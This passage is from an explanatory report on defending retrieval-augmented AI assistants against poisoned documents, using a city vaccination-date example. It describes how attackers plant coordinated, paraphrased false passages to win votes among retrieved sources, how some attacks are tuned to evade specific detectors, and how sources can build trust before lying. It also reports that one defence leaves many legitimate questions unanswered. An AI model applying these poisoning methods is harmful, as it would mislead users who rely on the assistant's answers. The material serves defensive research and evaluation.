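If two groups are the same size, ReliabilityRAG picks the one containing the highest-ranked passage. If both contain that passage, it compares their next-highest-ranked passages. The result therefore depends on what the ranking measures. Shen and colleagues designed ReliabilityRAG for web search, where decades of work against spam have made top rankings hard to get. Xiang and colleagues ignore rank because attackers can manipulate it.

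Xiang's worry is more relevant to the city's assistant, because its basic retriever ranks passages by similarity alone, which an attacker can raise by matching the question's wording. Suppose the clinic's blog doesn't mention the date, so two passages support June and two posts support August. With the similarities from the earlier numerical example, the system would break the tie in favor of August, but if it first multiplied them by trust, it would choose June.

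### The theorem behind it

If the contradiction test is perfect and the clean passages are all relevant and agree with one another, the largest consistent group is exactly the clean passages whenever they are in the majority. The counting rule has the same majority limit.

Real contradiction tests make mistakes, so Shen and colleagues proved a second result. The attacker may corrupt at most one fifth of the $k$ passages, which leaves $b$ clean ones. Let $\varepsilon_1$ be the probability that the test wrongly finds a contradiction between two clean answers, and $\varepsilon_2$ the probability that it misses one between a clean answer and a planted one. The theorem requires

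$$\varepsilon_1 < \frac{\mu}{b} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon_2 < \frac{(1-\mu)\,b-1}{(1+\delta)\,e\,b}$$

where $\mu$ is a constant between 0 and ½, $\delta$ is a constant between 0 and 1, and $e$ is about 2.718. Under these conditions, the probability that a planted passage gets into the chosen group shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows, once $k$ is large enough.

These limits are demanding. With ten passages, two of them planted, and $\mu$ at ¼, the test can wrongly separate clean answers no more than about 3% of the time and miss no more than 23% of the real contradictions. The first limit tightens as the number of passages rises, to about 0.6% with 40 clean passages. The model that Shen and colleagues used was about 91% accurate on an ordinary benchmark and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those benchmarks also require it to tell agreement from irrelevance, so the error rates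 aren't directly comparable, but they give little reason for confidence that the model would meet the limits.

The proof also assumes that errors in the comparisons are independent, which seems doubtful under attack. If all the clean answers say "30 June", a wording that causes an error in one comparison will probably cause the same error in the others.

To see what happens with few passages, the researchers generated 5,000 random graphs for each combination of settings. They assumed a 5% error rate between clean answers and a 20% or 40% rate of missed contradictions. Planted passages almost never got into a largest group until more than about three of ten passages, or seven of twenty, were planted. These simulations still assumed that errors were independent.

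### Sampling from longer lists

Checking every subset becomes impractical with 50 passages. A second version of ReliabilityRAG therefore draws small random samples, favouring passages with higher weights, which can come from trust scores or from rank. In the tests, it drew 20 pairs of passages, and each passage had 90% of the weight of the one ranked above it. The model answered from each pair, and the system looked for the largest consistent group of answers.

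Suppose planted passages hold 10% of the total weight. A pair is then clean with probability 0.9² = 0.81. Shen and colleagues calculate that clean pairs have at least a 97.9% chance of making up the required majority of the 20 pairs. If the final step always works when most pairs are clean, the chance of a safe result is the same.

In a test with planted instructions, a single planted passage in first place stayed in the chosen group for 61.4% of RealtimeQA questions, even though it holds almost exactly 10% of the total with those weights. This is probably because most search results were irrelevant and led to "I don't know" answers. Once the system had dropped those answers, the planted passage had a much larger share of what remained. It stayed in for 12.3% of questions at rank 25 and 0.8% at rank 50.

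### How ReliabilityRAG performed

The table below compares the basic version with RobustRAG's keyword method when one of ten passages is a planted false text. The answering model is GPT-4o-mini. The RealtimeQA figures are percentages of correct answers, and the biography figures are scores out of 100 given by a second language model.

| Task and defence | No attack | False text ranked first | False text ranked last |
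|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, no defence | 77 | 45 | 55 |
| RealtimeQA, RobustRAG | 71 | 67 | 68 |
| RealtimeQA, ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 |
| Biographies, no defence | 81.0 | 75.2 | 72.9 |
| Biographies, RobustRAG | 61.2 | 60.9 | 64.8 |
| Biographies, ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 79.3 | 79.9 |

Both defences protected the short answers, but only ReliabilityRAG kept the quality of the biographies. RobustRAG lowered their quality more than the attack did, scoring below the undefended system even under attack.

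ReliabilityRAG also did better when an attacker controlled four of ten RealtimeQA passages, answering about 52% of questions correctly, compared with 26% for RobustRAG. But the test favoured ReliabilityRAG in two ways. The researchers had replaced irrelevant passages with rephrased relevant ones, and they put all the planted passages at the bottom of the list, where a defence that gives more weight to high-ranked passages works best.

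Another experiment casts doubt on how much the contradiction test contributes. The researchers reversed each of the test's results with a probability of 50%, which made them random. With Mistral-7B, ReliabilityRAG still answered 51% to 55% of questions correctly under attack, compared with 49% for the undefended model when the planted instructions came first and 12% when they came last. Even with a random graph, the system discards some passages, sometimes including the planted one. Dropping irrelevant passages beforehand may also help.

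Shen and colleagues tested one attack designed to get past their defence, in which the planted text made the model name both the right answer and the wrong one. The contradiction test rarely flags such an answer. When the planted passage ranked first, it stayed in the chosen group for 72.4% of questions instead of 61.4%. Accuracy didn't fall, because the final model usually picked the right answer from the two.

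A passage that passes the screening still goes back into a prompt with the others. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a passage could look harmless alone and mislead the model only when combined with others. RobustRAG's keyword method avoids this by keeping all passages out of the final prompt.

### Cordon-MAS keeps the passages away from the final model

In *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) make that separation the central rule of their design. They argue that a model can detect suspicious evidence and still act on it. In one test, they told a model to look for contradictions among its passages and ignore doubtful claims. Attack success fell only from 34% to 24%, and the model sometimes identified a contradiction while reasoning but then repeated the false claim.

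Cordon-MAS divides the work among four components with different access to the evidence:

1. The extractor reads the retrieved documents and turns them into short structured claims. A forum post might become "vaccination programme; ends on; 31 August", along with a record of its source.
2. The auditor sees only the claims. It checks whether other documents support each one and how much the answer depends on it.
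3. The gate decides whether the approved claims are sufficient to answer the question, too few, or in conflict.
4. The synthesiser writes the reply from approved claims alone and never sees the original documents.

The auditor gives each claim a risk score:

$$R = I \times (1 - S)$$

$I$ measures how much the answer changes when the system removes the claim. $S$ is the share of other documents' claims about the same subject that agree with this one. The auditor rejects a claim if $R$ is above 0.65, approves it if $R$ is 0.45 or below, and treats anything in between as uncertain.

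Suppose the government notice and the newspaper give 30 June, one forum post gives 31 August, and each claim has an influence of 0.9. The August claim has no support, so its risk is 0.9 and the auditor rejects it. Each June claim has support from one of the two other documents, so its risk is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and it passes.

Two more forum posts with the August date would reverse the result. Each August claim would then have support from two of the four other documents, so its risk would be 0.45 and it would pass. Each June claim would have support from only one, so its risk would be 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 and the auditor would reject the correct date.

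The formula also works poorly for facts that appear only once. If only the clinic's blog reports that a vaccine has run out, no other document supports the claim, and the answer depends on it entirely. The auditor uses this pattern to detect planted claims.

### Low attack success and many refusals

Yu and colleagues tested Cordon-MAS on five collections covering science, finance and general knowledge, with about 50 questions from each. For each question, they planted one document written to survive processing steps such as splitting and reranking. A language model judged whether each reply endorsed the planted false claim, which avoids the problems of string matching. Its verdicts matched those of human judges on 98 of 100 sampled replies.

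| Defence | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| TrustRAG, which filters and compares documents | 26.0% |
| Several models debating the answer | 16.8% |
| RobustRAG | 14.3% |
| Cordon-MAS | 2.1% |

The 2.1% represents five successful attacks out of 241. A repeat run gave 0.8%. On one collection, SciFact, which contains scientific claims, attack success was 2.0% in the main test but 26.5% in a larger sample of 100 different questions. The average therefore gives too precise an idea of how well the defence works.

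The auditor was the most important component. In a separate test, average attack success was 6% with the full system, 29% without the gate and 41% without the auditor. But many planted documents never reached the auditor. The system retrieved an average of 151 per collection, and only 42 of them produced any claims. Yu and colleagues warn that the extractor may have missed claims in some of the rest, in which case a better extractor would pass more false claims to the auditor.

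But Cordon-MAS also refused many questions. It answered 60% when nobody was attacking, ranging from 79% on MS MARCO to 40% on HotpotQA. Its extractor processes each document separately, so it misses conclusions that depend on two documents, as HotpotQA's often do. RobustRAG has a similar weakness, and Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones.

On the three collections where Yu and colleagues checked, 78% to 86% of the answers Cordon-MAS gave were correct, compared with 46% to 67% for the undefended system. Counting refusals as failures, they estimate that about 49% of all questions got a correct answer with Cordon-MAS and 53% without it. The undefended system gave a wrong or partly wrong answer to the remaining 47%, while Cordon-MAS usually declined to answer the questions it didn't get right. A resident who gets the wrong closing date has no reason to ring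 the clinic and check, as they could if they got no date.

Attackers can succeed much more often by planting several documents that support one another, as the example with three forum posts suggests. Yu and colleagues report that in a test of such coordinated poisoning, 70.3% of the false claims passed the audit and 63.3% got through the whole system. They conclude that against these attacks the auditor needs evidence from outside the retrieved documents, such as provenance or the authority of the source. Trust scores could supply some of this evidence.

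### Three other ways to use agreement

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looks for agreement among vectors instead of answers. It retrieves eight passages and forms every possible group of three, which gives 56 groups. It represents each group as a vector and chooses the one closest to most of the others, meaning the one at the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of all the groups. It then averages the vectors of the three passages in that group, giving more weight to passages that match the question better, and uses the result as input for the answering model.

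This works as long as most groups contain no planted passage. With one planted passage among eight, 35 of the 56 groups are clean. With two, only 20 are, which is less than half. A simple vote among eight passages could withstand three planted ones. Tan and colleagues set the poisoning rate in their main tests at 20%, which is between one and two passages in eight.

They also prove a limit on how far planted passages can move the final vector. This guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's certificate, because a small movement might still change the date in the answer and a large one might not.

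On MS MARCO with the model Vicuna-7B, PRA-RAG reduced the attack success rate from 33% to 1% and raised accuracy under attack from 35% to 68%. In the same test, RobustRAG had an attack success rate of 7% and an accuracy of 40%. With Mistral-7B on HotpotQA, PRA-RAG again had the lower attack success rate, 3% against 24%, but it answered only 37% of questions correctly, while RobustRAG answered 56% correctly. A system with a low attack success rate can therefore still give many answers that are wrong in some other way.

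*ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) searches for new evidence before it answers. It first removes passages that share too few words with the question, or suspiciously many. The model gives a candidate answer from each remaining passage. It then rewrites the question around each candidate and searches the index again, leaving out the passages that produced the candidates. Finally, it removes unsupported claims from the new evidence and combines what is left with its own knowledge.

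Wei and colleagues tested this against mixtures of three attack methods, with up to five planted documents per question, and call its robustness "competitive" with other defences. The second search helps in a large collection, but the city's index has perhaps six passages about the closing date. If the first search used five of them, including the official notice, only one would be left to check the answer against. The model's own knowledge is unlikely to help with such a local fact either.

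GuardRAG treats close agreement as a warning sign. In 896 of the 900 cases they examined, Jiao and colleagues found that planted passages about the same false answer resembled one another more than genuine passages did. Their system retrieves twice as many passages as it needs, removes near-duplicates and groups the rest into clusters of similar texts. It scores each cluster of three or more passages, with higher scores for clusters that are larger, more relevant to the question and made up of more similar passages, then deletes the highest-scoring cluster.

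With five planted passages per question from the *PoisonedRAG* collection, the attack's average success rate across six models was 4.0% on HotpotQA, 0.8% on Natural Questions and 8.0% on MS MARCO. A stronger version tailored to the retriever raised the rates to between 5.7% and 16.2%. GuardRAG wrongly removed up to 10% of the legitimate passages in these tests.

GuardRAG would probably catch three forum posts that give the August date in similar words, while a vote might accept them. It would miss a single such post because it never deletes a cluster smaller than three, though a vote would usually reject that post. GuardRAG could also delete honest sources. If the newspaper, the clinic and the government site all paraphrase the same press release, they may form the tightest cluster and be deleted together. Wei and colleagues add that planted passages made by different methods don't consistently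 resemble one another, so clustering may miss some of them.

### Model calls and delay

Most of these defences call a language model several times for each question a resident asks. The table shows how many calls each one needs under its usual settings.

| Defence | Language-model calls per question | Measured delay |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG, keywords, 10 passages | 11 | 1.9 to 3.7 times the undefended system |
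| ReliabilityRAG, 10 passages | 11, plus up to 45 contradiction tests | 0.61 seconds, up from 0.17 |
| ReliabilityRAG with sampling, 50 passages | 21, plus up to 190 contradiction tests | 1.32 seconds, up from 0.25 |
| Cordon-MAS | 3 to 4 | 2.2 times the undefended system |
| PRA-RAG, 8 passages | 1, plus comparisons among 56 groups | about 6 seconds |
| ShieldRAG, 5 passages | up to 13 | – |
| GuardRAG | 1 | – |

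Eleven calls don't take eleven times as long, because each covers only one passage and the system can run them at the same time. In ReliabilityRAG, the contradiction tests took only about 0.03 seconds for ten passages, and generating the separate answers took most of the extra time. Shen and colleagues suggest using a smaller model for those answers, though it might miss subtler attacks.

The delays in the table come from different computers and models, so they are a poor basis for ranking the defences. Tan and colleagues timed RobustRAG at 26 to 27 seconds per question, while Xiang and colleagues measured less than two seconds for short answers. Cordon-MAS needs few calls, but they are long. Its test runs on 50 clean questions took 32 to 48 minutes, or roughly 40 to 60 seconds per question. Yu and colleagues put its running cost at 2.8 times that of an undefended system.

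## When does agreement among documents mislead?

Every vote among documents assumes that most are honest and that their errors are independent. Suppose three sources are each right about closing dates 80% of the time. If each checks the date for itself, at least two will be right 89.6% of the time, and a date that all three give will be wrong less than 2% of the time. If two copy the third, all three always agree, and they are wrong 20% of the time. Three matching dates in the health assistant's results could come from either case, so the match alone doesn't show which error rate applies.

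### How three passages win a vote

An attacker can create a false majority without outnumbering the honest pages in an index, because cross-checking compares only the retrieved passages. In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, Li, Guo and Xu (2027) measured how often a few planted passages become that majority. They studied coordinated poisoning in which the planted passages make the same false claim in different words.

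Each of 1,000 questions from Natural Questions had three planted passages and 50 ordinary ones as candidates for the top five results. Over four runs, at least one planted passage reached the top five in 94.1% of cases, and all three did in 52.9%.

The researchers then tried RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG, which answer from each passage separately before combining the results. For answers of a few words, the researchers' versions of the two methods amount to the same plain vote and gave identical replies. On questions where at least one planted passage reached the model, voting lowered the attack success rate only slightly, from 57.6% without a defence to 51.2%. Clean accuracy fell from 32.8% to 21.6%.

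The attack's success rate rose sharply between one planted passage and two, which the average doesn't show. With one in the top five, the attack succeeded against the vote 22.8% of the time, compared with 51.9% for two and 59.1% for three. In a separate test that kept the question and the honest passages the same, one planted passage misled the undefended model 48.4% of the time, and three misled it 57.8% of the time. Voting therefore gives real protection against one planted passage but almost none against two.

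The theorems behind the two defences are sound, but they hold only under stated conditions, which retrieved passages often don't meet. ReliabilityRAG's theorem assumes the attacker controls at most a fifth of the passages. RobustRAG's certificate covers a fixed number of planted passages, and only for questions where enough clean passages support the right answer. Two planted passages in five are a minority, but they can still win if the honest passages are unhelpful. If both planted passages give 31 August, one honest passage gives 30 June and the other two don't mention the date, 31 August wins by 2 to 1.

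The headline figures probably overstate the danger to a large index. The planted passages skipped the first stage of retrieval, a keyword search that would have removed some of them. When Li and colleagues put the passages in the full index instead, at least one reached the top five in 76.6% of cases, and all three did in only 19.9%. Once a planted passage got through, the attack still succeeded 51.3% of the time without a defence and 41.7% of the time against the vote.

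Retrieving more passages also made the vote more reliable. When 20 were retrieved, three planted passages could no longer form a majority, and the attack success rate against RobustRAG fell to 20.5%. Retrieving more from the city's index would not add many genuine passages to the vote, because the index has too few about the closing date.

### CoordGuard looks for the group that agrees too well

Li and colleagues built a detector, CoordGuard, that treats close agreement as a warning sign, as GuardRAG does. Planted passages have to match the question to reach the top five, and they have to resemble one another in meaning because they all make the same claim. CoordGuard measures both properties with an embedding model. For each pair of retrieved passages, it calculates

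$$W_{ij} = S_{ij} \times \min(s_i, s_j)$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the similarity of the two passages to each other, and $s_i$ and $s_j$ are their similarities to the question. Two forum posts about the August date might have a similarity of 0.90 to each other, and of 0.90 and 0.85 to the question. Their link is then 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765. Two bus timetables might resemble each other even more closely, at 0.95, but if their similarity to the question is only 0.10, their link is 0.095.

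The software groups passages whose links are unusually strong for that question. It scores each group of two or more passages by how alike they are, how well they match the question and how many there are, but it does not check which claim is true.

CoordGuard has two settings. One always deletes the highest-scoring group. The other, a gate, deletes that group only if its score exceeds a threshold. The operator sets the threshold using ordinary questions that nobody has attacked, so no examples of poisoning are needed. In the version below, 80% of those questions scored under the threshold.

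| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 32.8% |
| Vote (RobustRAG or ReliabilityRAG) | 51.2% | 21.6% |
| CoordGuard, always deleting, separate embedding model | 16.7% | 19.2% |
| CoordGuard, always deleting, retriever's own embedding model | 21.1% | 25.4% |
| CoordGuard, gate, retriever's own embedding model | 33.1% | 31.5% |

Always deleting gives the best protection, but with the separate embedding model it removed passages for 90% of ordinary questions, usually about half of the five passages. The gate keeps nearly all the clean accuracy but lets through about twice as many attacks. Either way, the check takes around 0.03 seconds and needs no extra calls to a language model.

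The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the questions. On HotpotQA, always deleting reduced the attack success rate from 73.5% to 30.9% and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points, compared with 13.6 points on Natural Questions.

Deleting planted passages doesn't by itself make a model answer correctly. Li and colleagues tested this on the questions for which the undefended model had given the attacker's answer. With CoordGuard set to always delete, the model answered 21.0% of them correctly, repeated the attacker's answer on 12.2%, gave another wrong answer on 60.8% and abstained on 6%. Replacing the deleted passages with lower-ranked ones raised the share of correct answers to 40.2%, but the test was favourable because the lower ranks contained no planted text.

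An attacker who knows about the detector can weaken it somewhat. Selecting planted passages for their low scores raised the attack's success rate against the always-deleting setting from 18.0% to 21.9%. A gate that reacted only to the top 5% of scores did much worse, letting through 50.5% of attacks. No test covered an attacker who optimises against the whole system, or an answering model with more than nine billion parameters.

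CoordGuard's results also cast doubt on defences that keep the most consistent evidence. SeCon-RAG divides the passages into two clusters and keeps the one whose passages agree more with each other. In a smaller comparison under the same attack, the attack success rate was 40.7% against SeCon-RAG and 15.3% against CoordGuard, because the more consistent cluster was often the planted one.

### Why different wording matters

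Deleting duplicates is an obvious way to stop repeated claims from winning. Lee and Kim (2026) tested how well this works in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* by comparing groups of six nearly identical planted passages with groups of six that made the same claim in different words.

A filter that measures word overlap caught every group of identical copies and none of the varied ones. It flagged two passages if the words they shared made up at least 60% of all the distinct words in the pair.

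A filter that compares meaning does better, but it also flags legitimate passages on the same topic. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, it caught 85.8% of the varied groups and wrongly flagged 1.8% of legitimate pairs. Lowering the threshold to 0.90 raised these figures to 98.6% and 12.1%. At 0.99, it flagged hardly any legitimate pairs but caught only 2.0% of the varied groups. In the vaccination example, the filter could wrongly flag the city's notice and the newspaper's report of it.

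Different wording also made the claims more persuasive. Lee and Kim gave the model Qwen2.5-72B ten passages for each of 500 questions. Six were planted, two supported the right answer and two were filler. They sorted the replies into four outcomes:

| Outcome | Identical copies | Varied wording |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| Attacker's answer | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| Abstention | 38.2% | 30.8% |
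| Some other wrong answer | 41.4% | 27.2% |

An attack success rate counts only the second row. By that measure, the identical copies almost always failed, but the model answered only 16.4% of the questions correctly. It is useful to separate the last two rows because a wrong date harms a resident more than no date.

Two models with nearly the same attack success rate can therefore fail very differently. On a larger set of 2,982 questions with the same mix of passages, Qwen2.5-72B gave the attacker's answer 21.2% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 21.0%. Qwen abstained on 36.0% of the questions and gave some other wrong answer on 23.8%. GPT-OSS abstained on 19.5% and gave some other wrong answer on 41.0%, although some of its errors were replies that ran over the length limit.

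Some of these failures would have happened without the attack. With ordinary retrieval and no planted passages, Qwen already abstained or gave an unrelated wrong answer on 52% of the questions. It is fairer to measure the attack's effect on the questions Qwen answered correctly without planted passages. With six planted passages in the context, it still answered 30% of those correctly, switched to the attacker's answer on 26%, abstained on 31% and made some other error on 12%.

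The comparison of wordings used one model and always had six planted passages in ten, which is a severe test. The effect might be much larger or smaller with two in ten.

### Reprinted news

Honest publishers can distort a vote too. Newspapers reprint agency stories, and the clinic's blog might take its date from the newspaper. If the original contains a misprint, every copy repeats it.

Language models often treat copies of a report as independent confirmation. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) gave four models a claim in a single news report, then in three identical copies under the names of three outlets. With the copies, the share of claims accepted rose from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2, from 21% to 90% for phi4, and from 64% to 76% for Gemini Pro. Three copies from the same outlet had much less effect, so most of the increase came from the extra outlet names. Gemini Pro accepted every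 claim when the three reports used different wording.

These results seem to clash with Lee and Kim's, in which the model rarely gave the answer supported by identical copies, possibly because it also had two passages supporting the right answer. But Schuster and colleagues found that repetition could outweigh a conflicting government source, so the outcome probably also depends on the model and the set-up.

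### Catching copiers by their mistakes

Software can sometimes detect copying without being told who copied whom. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presents a method for this. It starts with an example in which five sources list the employers of five researchers. One source is entirely right, but two others copy from a source that is wrong about three of the researchers, so a majority vote gets those three wrong.

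Shared mistakes suggest that documents agree because of copying. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) compares this test to the way teachers spot copying in a multiple-choice quiz. Two pupils who give the same odd wrong answers have probably copied, whereas matching right answers may just mean that both studied.

The strength of the clue follows from a short calculation. Let each source be wrong a share $\varepsilon$ of the time, with $n$ possible wrong values, and let a copier take a share $c$ of its values from the other source. The probability that two sources give the same wrong value is

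$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{n}\ \text{if they are independent,} \qquad \varepsilon c + (1-c)\frac{\varepsilon^2}{n}\ \text{if one copies the other.}$$

With the settings that Dong and colleagues used for real data ($\varepsilon = 0.2$, $n = 100$, $c = 0.8$), the probability that two sources share a mistake is 0.0004 without copying and about 0.16 if one copies the other. Copying therefore makes a shared mistake 400 times as likely. It makes a shared correct value only 1.2 times as likely, raising the probability from 0.64 to 0.768.

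Once the software detects likely copying, it reduces the copier's vote to the part that is probably independent. If it assigns 100% probability to the newspaper and the clinic's blog each copying 80% of their facts from the government site, each gets 0.2 votes. The three sources together have 1.4 votes instead of 3. In *Data Fusion*, a later account of the method, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015) stress that this adjustment has to start in the first round. Otherwise a widely copied mistake wins the first vote, and the software then treats the sources that share it as accurate.

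The main test used 24,364 listings from 877 online bookshops, which often disagreed about who had written a book. For 100 books with known authors, a plain vote was right 71% of the time. Weighting shops by accuracy raised this to 79%, while allowing for copying instead raised it to 83%. Doing both gave 87%, and also treating similar author lists as partial agreement gave 89%. Being copied was no sign of quality, as a vote among only the ten most-copied shops was right just 58% of the time.

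Copy detection works poorly when the original source is accurate. Li, Gao and colleagues point out in their truth discovery survey that a source copying from an accurate one leaves few shared mistakes to find. The newspaper could reprint the city's notices faithfully for years and look independent. The copying would do no harm until the city published a wrong date, but the software would then have no earlier shared errors from which to detect it. The method also needs sources that cover many of the same facts. Dong's team compared only pairs of shops with at least ten books in common, and the city's four sources are likely to share far fewer facts about one programme.

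Deliberate copiers can also disguise themselves. In a simulation with 25 other sources, even 1,000 planted sources that copied everything from one another could not change a single fact. Four planted sources could change one fact when they were mostly accurate on other subjects and did not always match one another. Changing five facts at once took more than 700 such sources. The attacker who wants residents to miss one deadline needs to change only one fact, so sources that earn trust before they lie are a danger here as well.

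### Pages written by the same models

AI-written text could add another kind of false agreement. Two website owners may ask the same language model about the programme and publish the same mistake from its answers, without either copying the other.

Text written or edited by language models is now common on the web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained such text. The share was 29.5% on .com addresses but 5.8% on .gov addresses, and it was higher on the least-linked sites (27.5%) than on the most-linked ones (11.6%). These estimates correct for the errors of AI-text detectors, which miss some AI writing and wrongly flag some human writing.

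Pew Research Center's *how much of the internet is written with ai* (2026) gives lower figures, based on 490,000 English-language pages. About one in ten .com pages showed signs of AI authorship in 2026, compared with 4.6% of .org pages and around 1% of .edu and .gov pages. The two studies sampled and counted differently, so the gap between their figures is hard to interpret, but both found much less AI text on government pages than on commercial ones. Pew also found signs of AI in over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release, but this covers only pages with a publication date in their code, which Pew puts at 10% to 15% of the total.

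AI search services cite AI-generated pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about health, politics and the environment to four services and ran a detector on the text of 19,154 cited pages. It classed about 16% as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The true shares may be higher, because the detector missed 31% of a sample of articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written.

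None of these studies measured whether the AI-written pages were wrong or repeated one another's errors, so their figures show how much text might lack independent fact-checking but not how often it misleads a vote. A doctor who uses a language model to tidy up a paragraph is still an independent source, and an AI-written page can be accurate.

Some designers already allow for the risk. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) describes a system that does not count two chains of evidence as confirmation if they share a model family or an original source. But this requires knowing which model was involved, and web pages seldom include that information. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 of the pages that their detector had flagged and found no statement that AI had helped to write them.

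### Counting origins instead of pages

A better vote would count where the information came from. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a model traces each page's support for a claim to its original source, then groups pages that share a source. Two pages confirm a claim only if their original sources differ. A newspaper report based on a city's press release therefore doesn't confirm the release, even though the newspaper is a separate organisation.

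*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) uses a simulation to show how much a shared origin can matter. Two methods each combined 16 reports into a range of likely values. One treated the reports as independent, and the other took account of their origins. When all 16 reports came from one origin, the first method's range contained the true value only 40% of the time, compared with 86% for the second. When every report had its own origin, the figure was 92.7% for both methods.

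Counting each origin exactly once can go too far the other way. A reporter who reads the press release and then rings the health department has done some checking. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives a standard formula for such partial dependence. If $k$ sources estimate a number and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, they are worth

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent sources. Three sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.5, and no number of further sources with the same correlation can bring the total to 2. The formula assumes errors that follow a bell curve, so it applies only loosely to closing dates. In practice, an operator would also have to guess $\rho$.

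*Copies Are Not Confirmations* suggests that telling the answering model about shared origins is an unreliable way to correct for them. After a note explained that three copies came from one source, Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted nearly as many claims as before. Gemini Pro rejected every claim, including true ones, although it had accepted 64% of claims from a single report with no note. It seems to have treated the note as a warning rather than a reason to count the three copies as one report. An operator would do better to group the passages by origin in software before any vote.

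Software that checks whether documents are independent can use links, credits to news agencies and matching text, but it can't detect hidden ownership. One company may run several health sites under different names, and one person may control three forum accounts. If their pages are worded differently and don't share too many mistakes, duplicate filters and copy detection are unlikely to connect them.

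The operator can instead treat sources as one origin until evidence shows that they are separate. All accounts on the city's forum would share a single vote, which has the same drawback for honest users as capping the forum's combined weight. Sites whose owners the operator can't identify could also share a vote.

### When only one source can know

The newspaper and the clinic's blog both took the closing date of 30 June from the city's notice, so the three pages have one origin. The forum posts about 31 August also count as one origin. Counting origins instead of pages therefore reduces a comfortable majority for the correct date to a tie.

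Looking for more confirmation won't help, because the city sets the programme's end date and every correct statement of that date traces back to the city. If the assistant required two independent origins, it could never give residents the right date, even when nobody was attacking it.

The same problem shows up in tests. Li and colleagues examined the ordinary questions on which CoordGuard made the model's answers worse. In 80% of them, the evidence came from a single source, and CoordGuard had deleted the only passages that supported the right answer. Near-duplicates accounted for 1%, so a better duplicate filter would have prevented few of the losses. Cordon-MAS has a similar weakness with facts that appear only once.

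Agreement can favour a date that used to be right. If the city moves the deadline from 30 June to 15 June, its notice will change first. Until the newspaper and the clinic update their pages, two of the three sources will still give the old date. Residents who trust the majority will arrive up to 15 days late.

The assistant therefore needs a separate rule for facts that one body decides or records. For each kind of fact, the operator names a source to be accepted without corroboration, even if most other sources disagree. The city would be that source for its own deadlines and fees, and the clinic for its opening hours and vaccine stocks. The rule should identify the source by the exact page or section that the crawler fetched, not by a name in the text.

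With this rule, the assistant would answer "30 June, according to the city's notice" and say when the crawler last copied the page. Conflicting dates elsewhere would not change the answer, but they could trigger a new crawl of the notice or an alert to staff. A newspaper report of an extension might be the first sign that the notice is out of date.

The operator has to keep the list narrow. The city decides when the programme ends, but residents' reports should count for more on whether its buildings are accessible. If only one source reports something and no source has special authority, the assistant can attribute the claim to that source or abstain. A single forum post saying that the clinic has run out of vaccine might justify advising people to ring before setting out, but not stating as fact that there is none.

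The rule also makes a hacked city site more dangerous, because an altered notice would override any number of other pages. Checking changes to these few pages is therefore even more important than it is under trust scores.

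## What should be checked before a crawled page enters the index?

If the assistant takes the closing date from the city's notice whatever other pages say, the operator has to make sure that each new copy of the notice is genuine. An ingestion gate is the place to do this, before any passage from the page reaches the index. Official guidance and a research system called RAGShield supply most of the checks, which fit together in this order:

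1. The crawler confirms that the page's address is on a list of allowed sources.
2. It records what it fetched and when, and calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the content.
3. Software removes any text that a human visitor could not see.
4. It compares the rest with the last approved version of the page.
5. It looks for duplicates of other pages and for contradictions with them.
6. It admits the page, holds it for a person to check, or rejects it.

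Suppose that on Friday 12 June the city moves the end of the vaccination programme from 30 June to 15 June and updates its notice. That evening, somebody posts on the forum that the programme will run until 31 August. The gate should admit the new notice quickly and stop the forum post from misleading anyone. But a hacker's edit to the notice would look the same as one by the city's staff, because either would change one date on an official page.

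### Allowed sources and the fetch record

*LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, an entry in a list of security risks from the software security non-profit OWASP, advises operators to accept data only from trusted and verified sources. The list's 2026 edition keeps the category, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

The US National Security Agency is less confident about lists of trusted sites. Its *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends authoritative sources where possible, but calls decisions about which crawled domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient". For crawled data it prefers consensus, such as accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. It advises organisations that lack the resources for proper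 checks to avoid crawled datasets until some trust infrastructure exists. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends the guidance to federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

That advice mainly applies to very large training collections. The health assistant's operator can examine all four sources, and consensus is the wrong test for a date that only the city can set. The list should name sections of sites as well as domains, so that the notice counts as a city announcement and the August post as forum content. Both pages pass this step. The crawler should also check the final URL after any redirects and hold every page from a domain that has changed owner.

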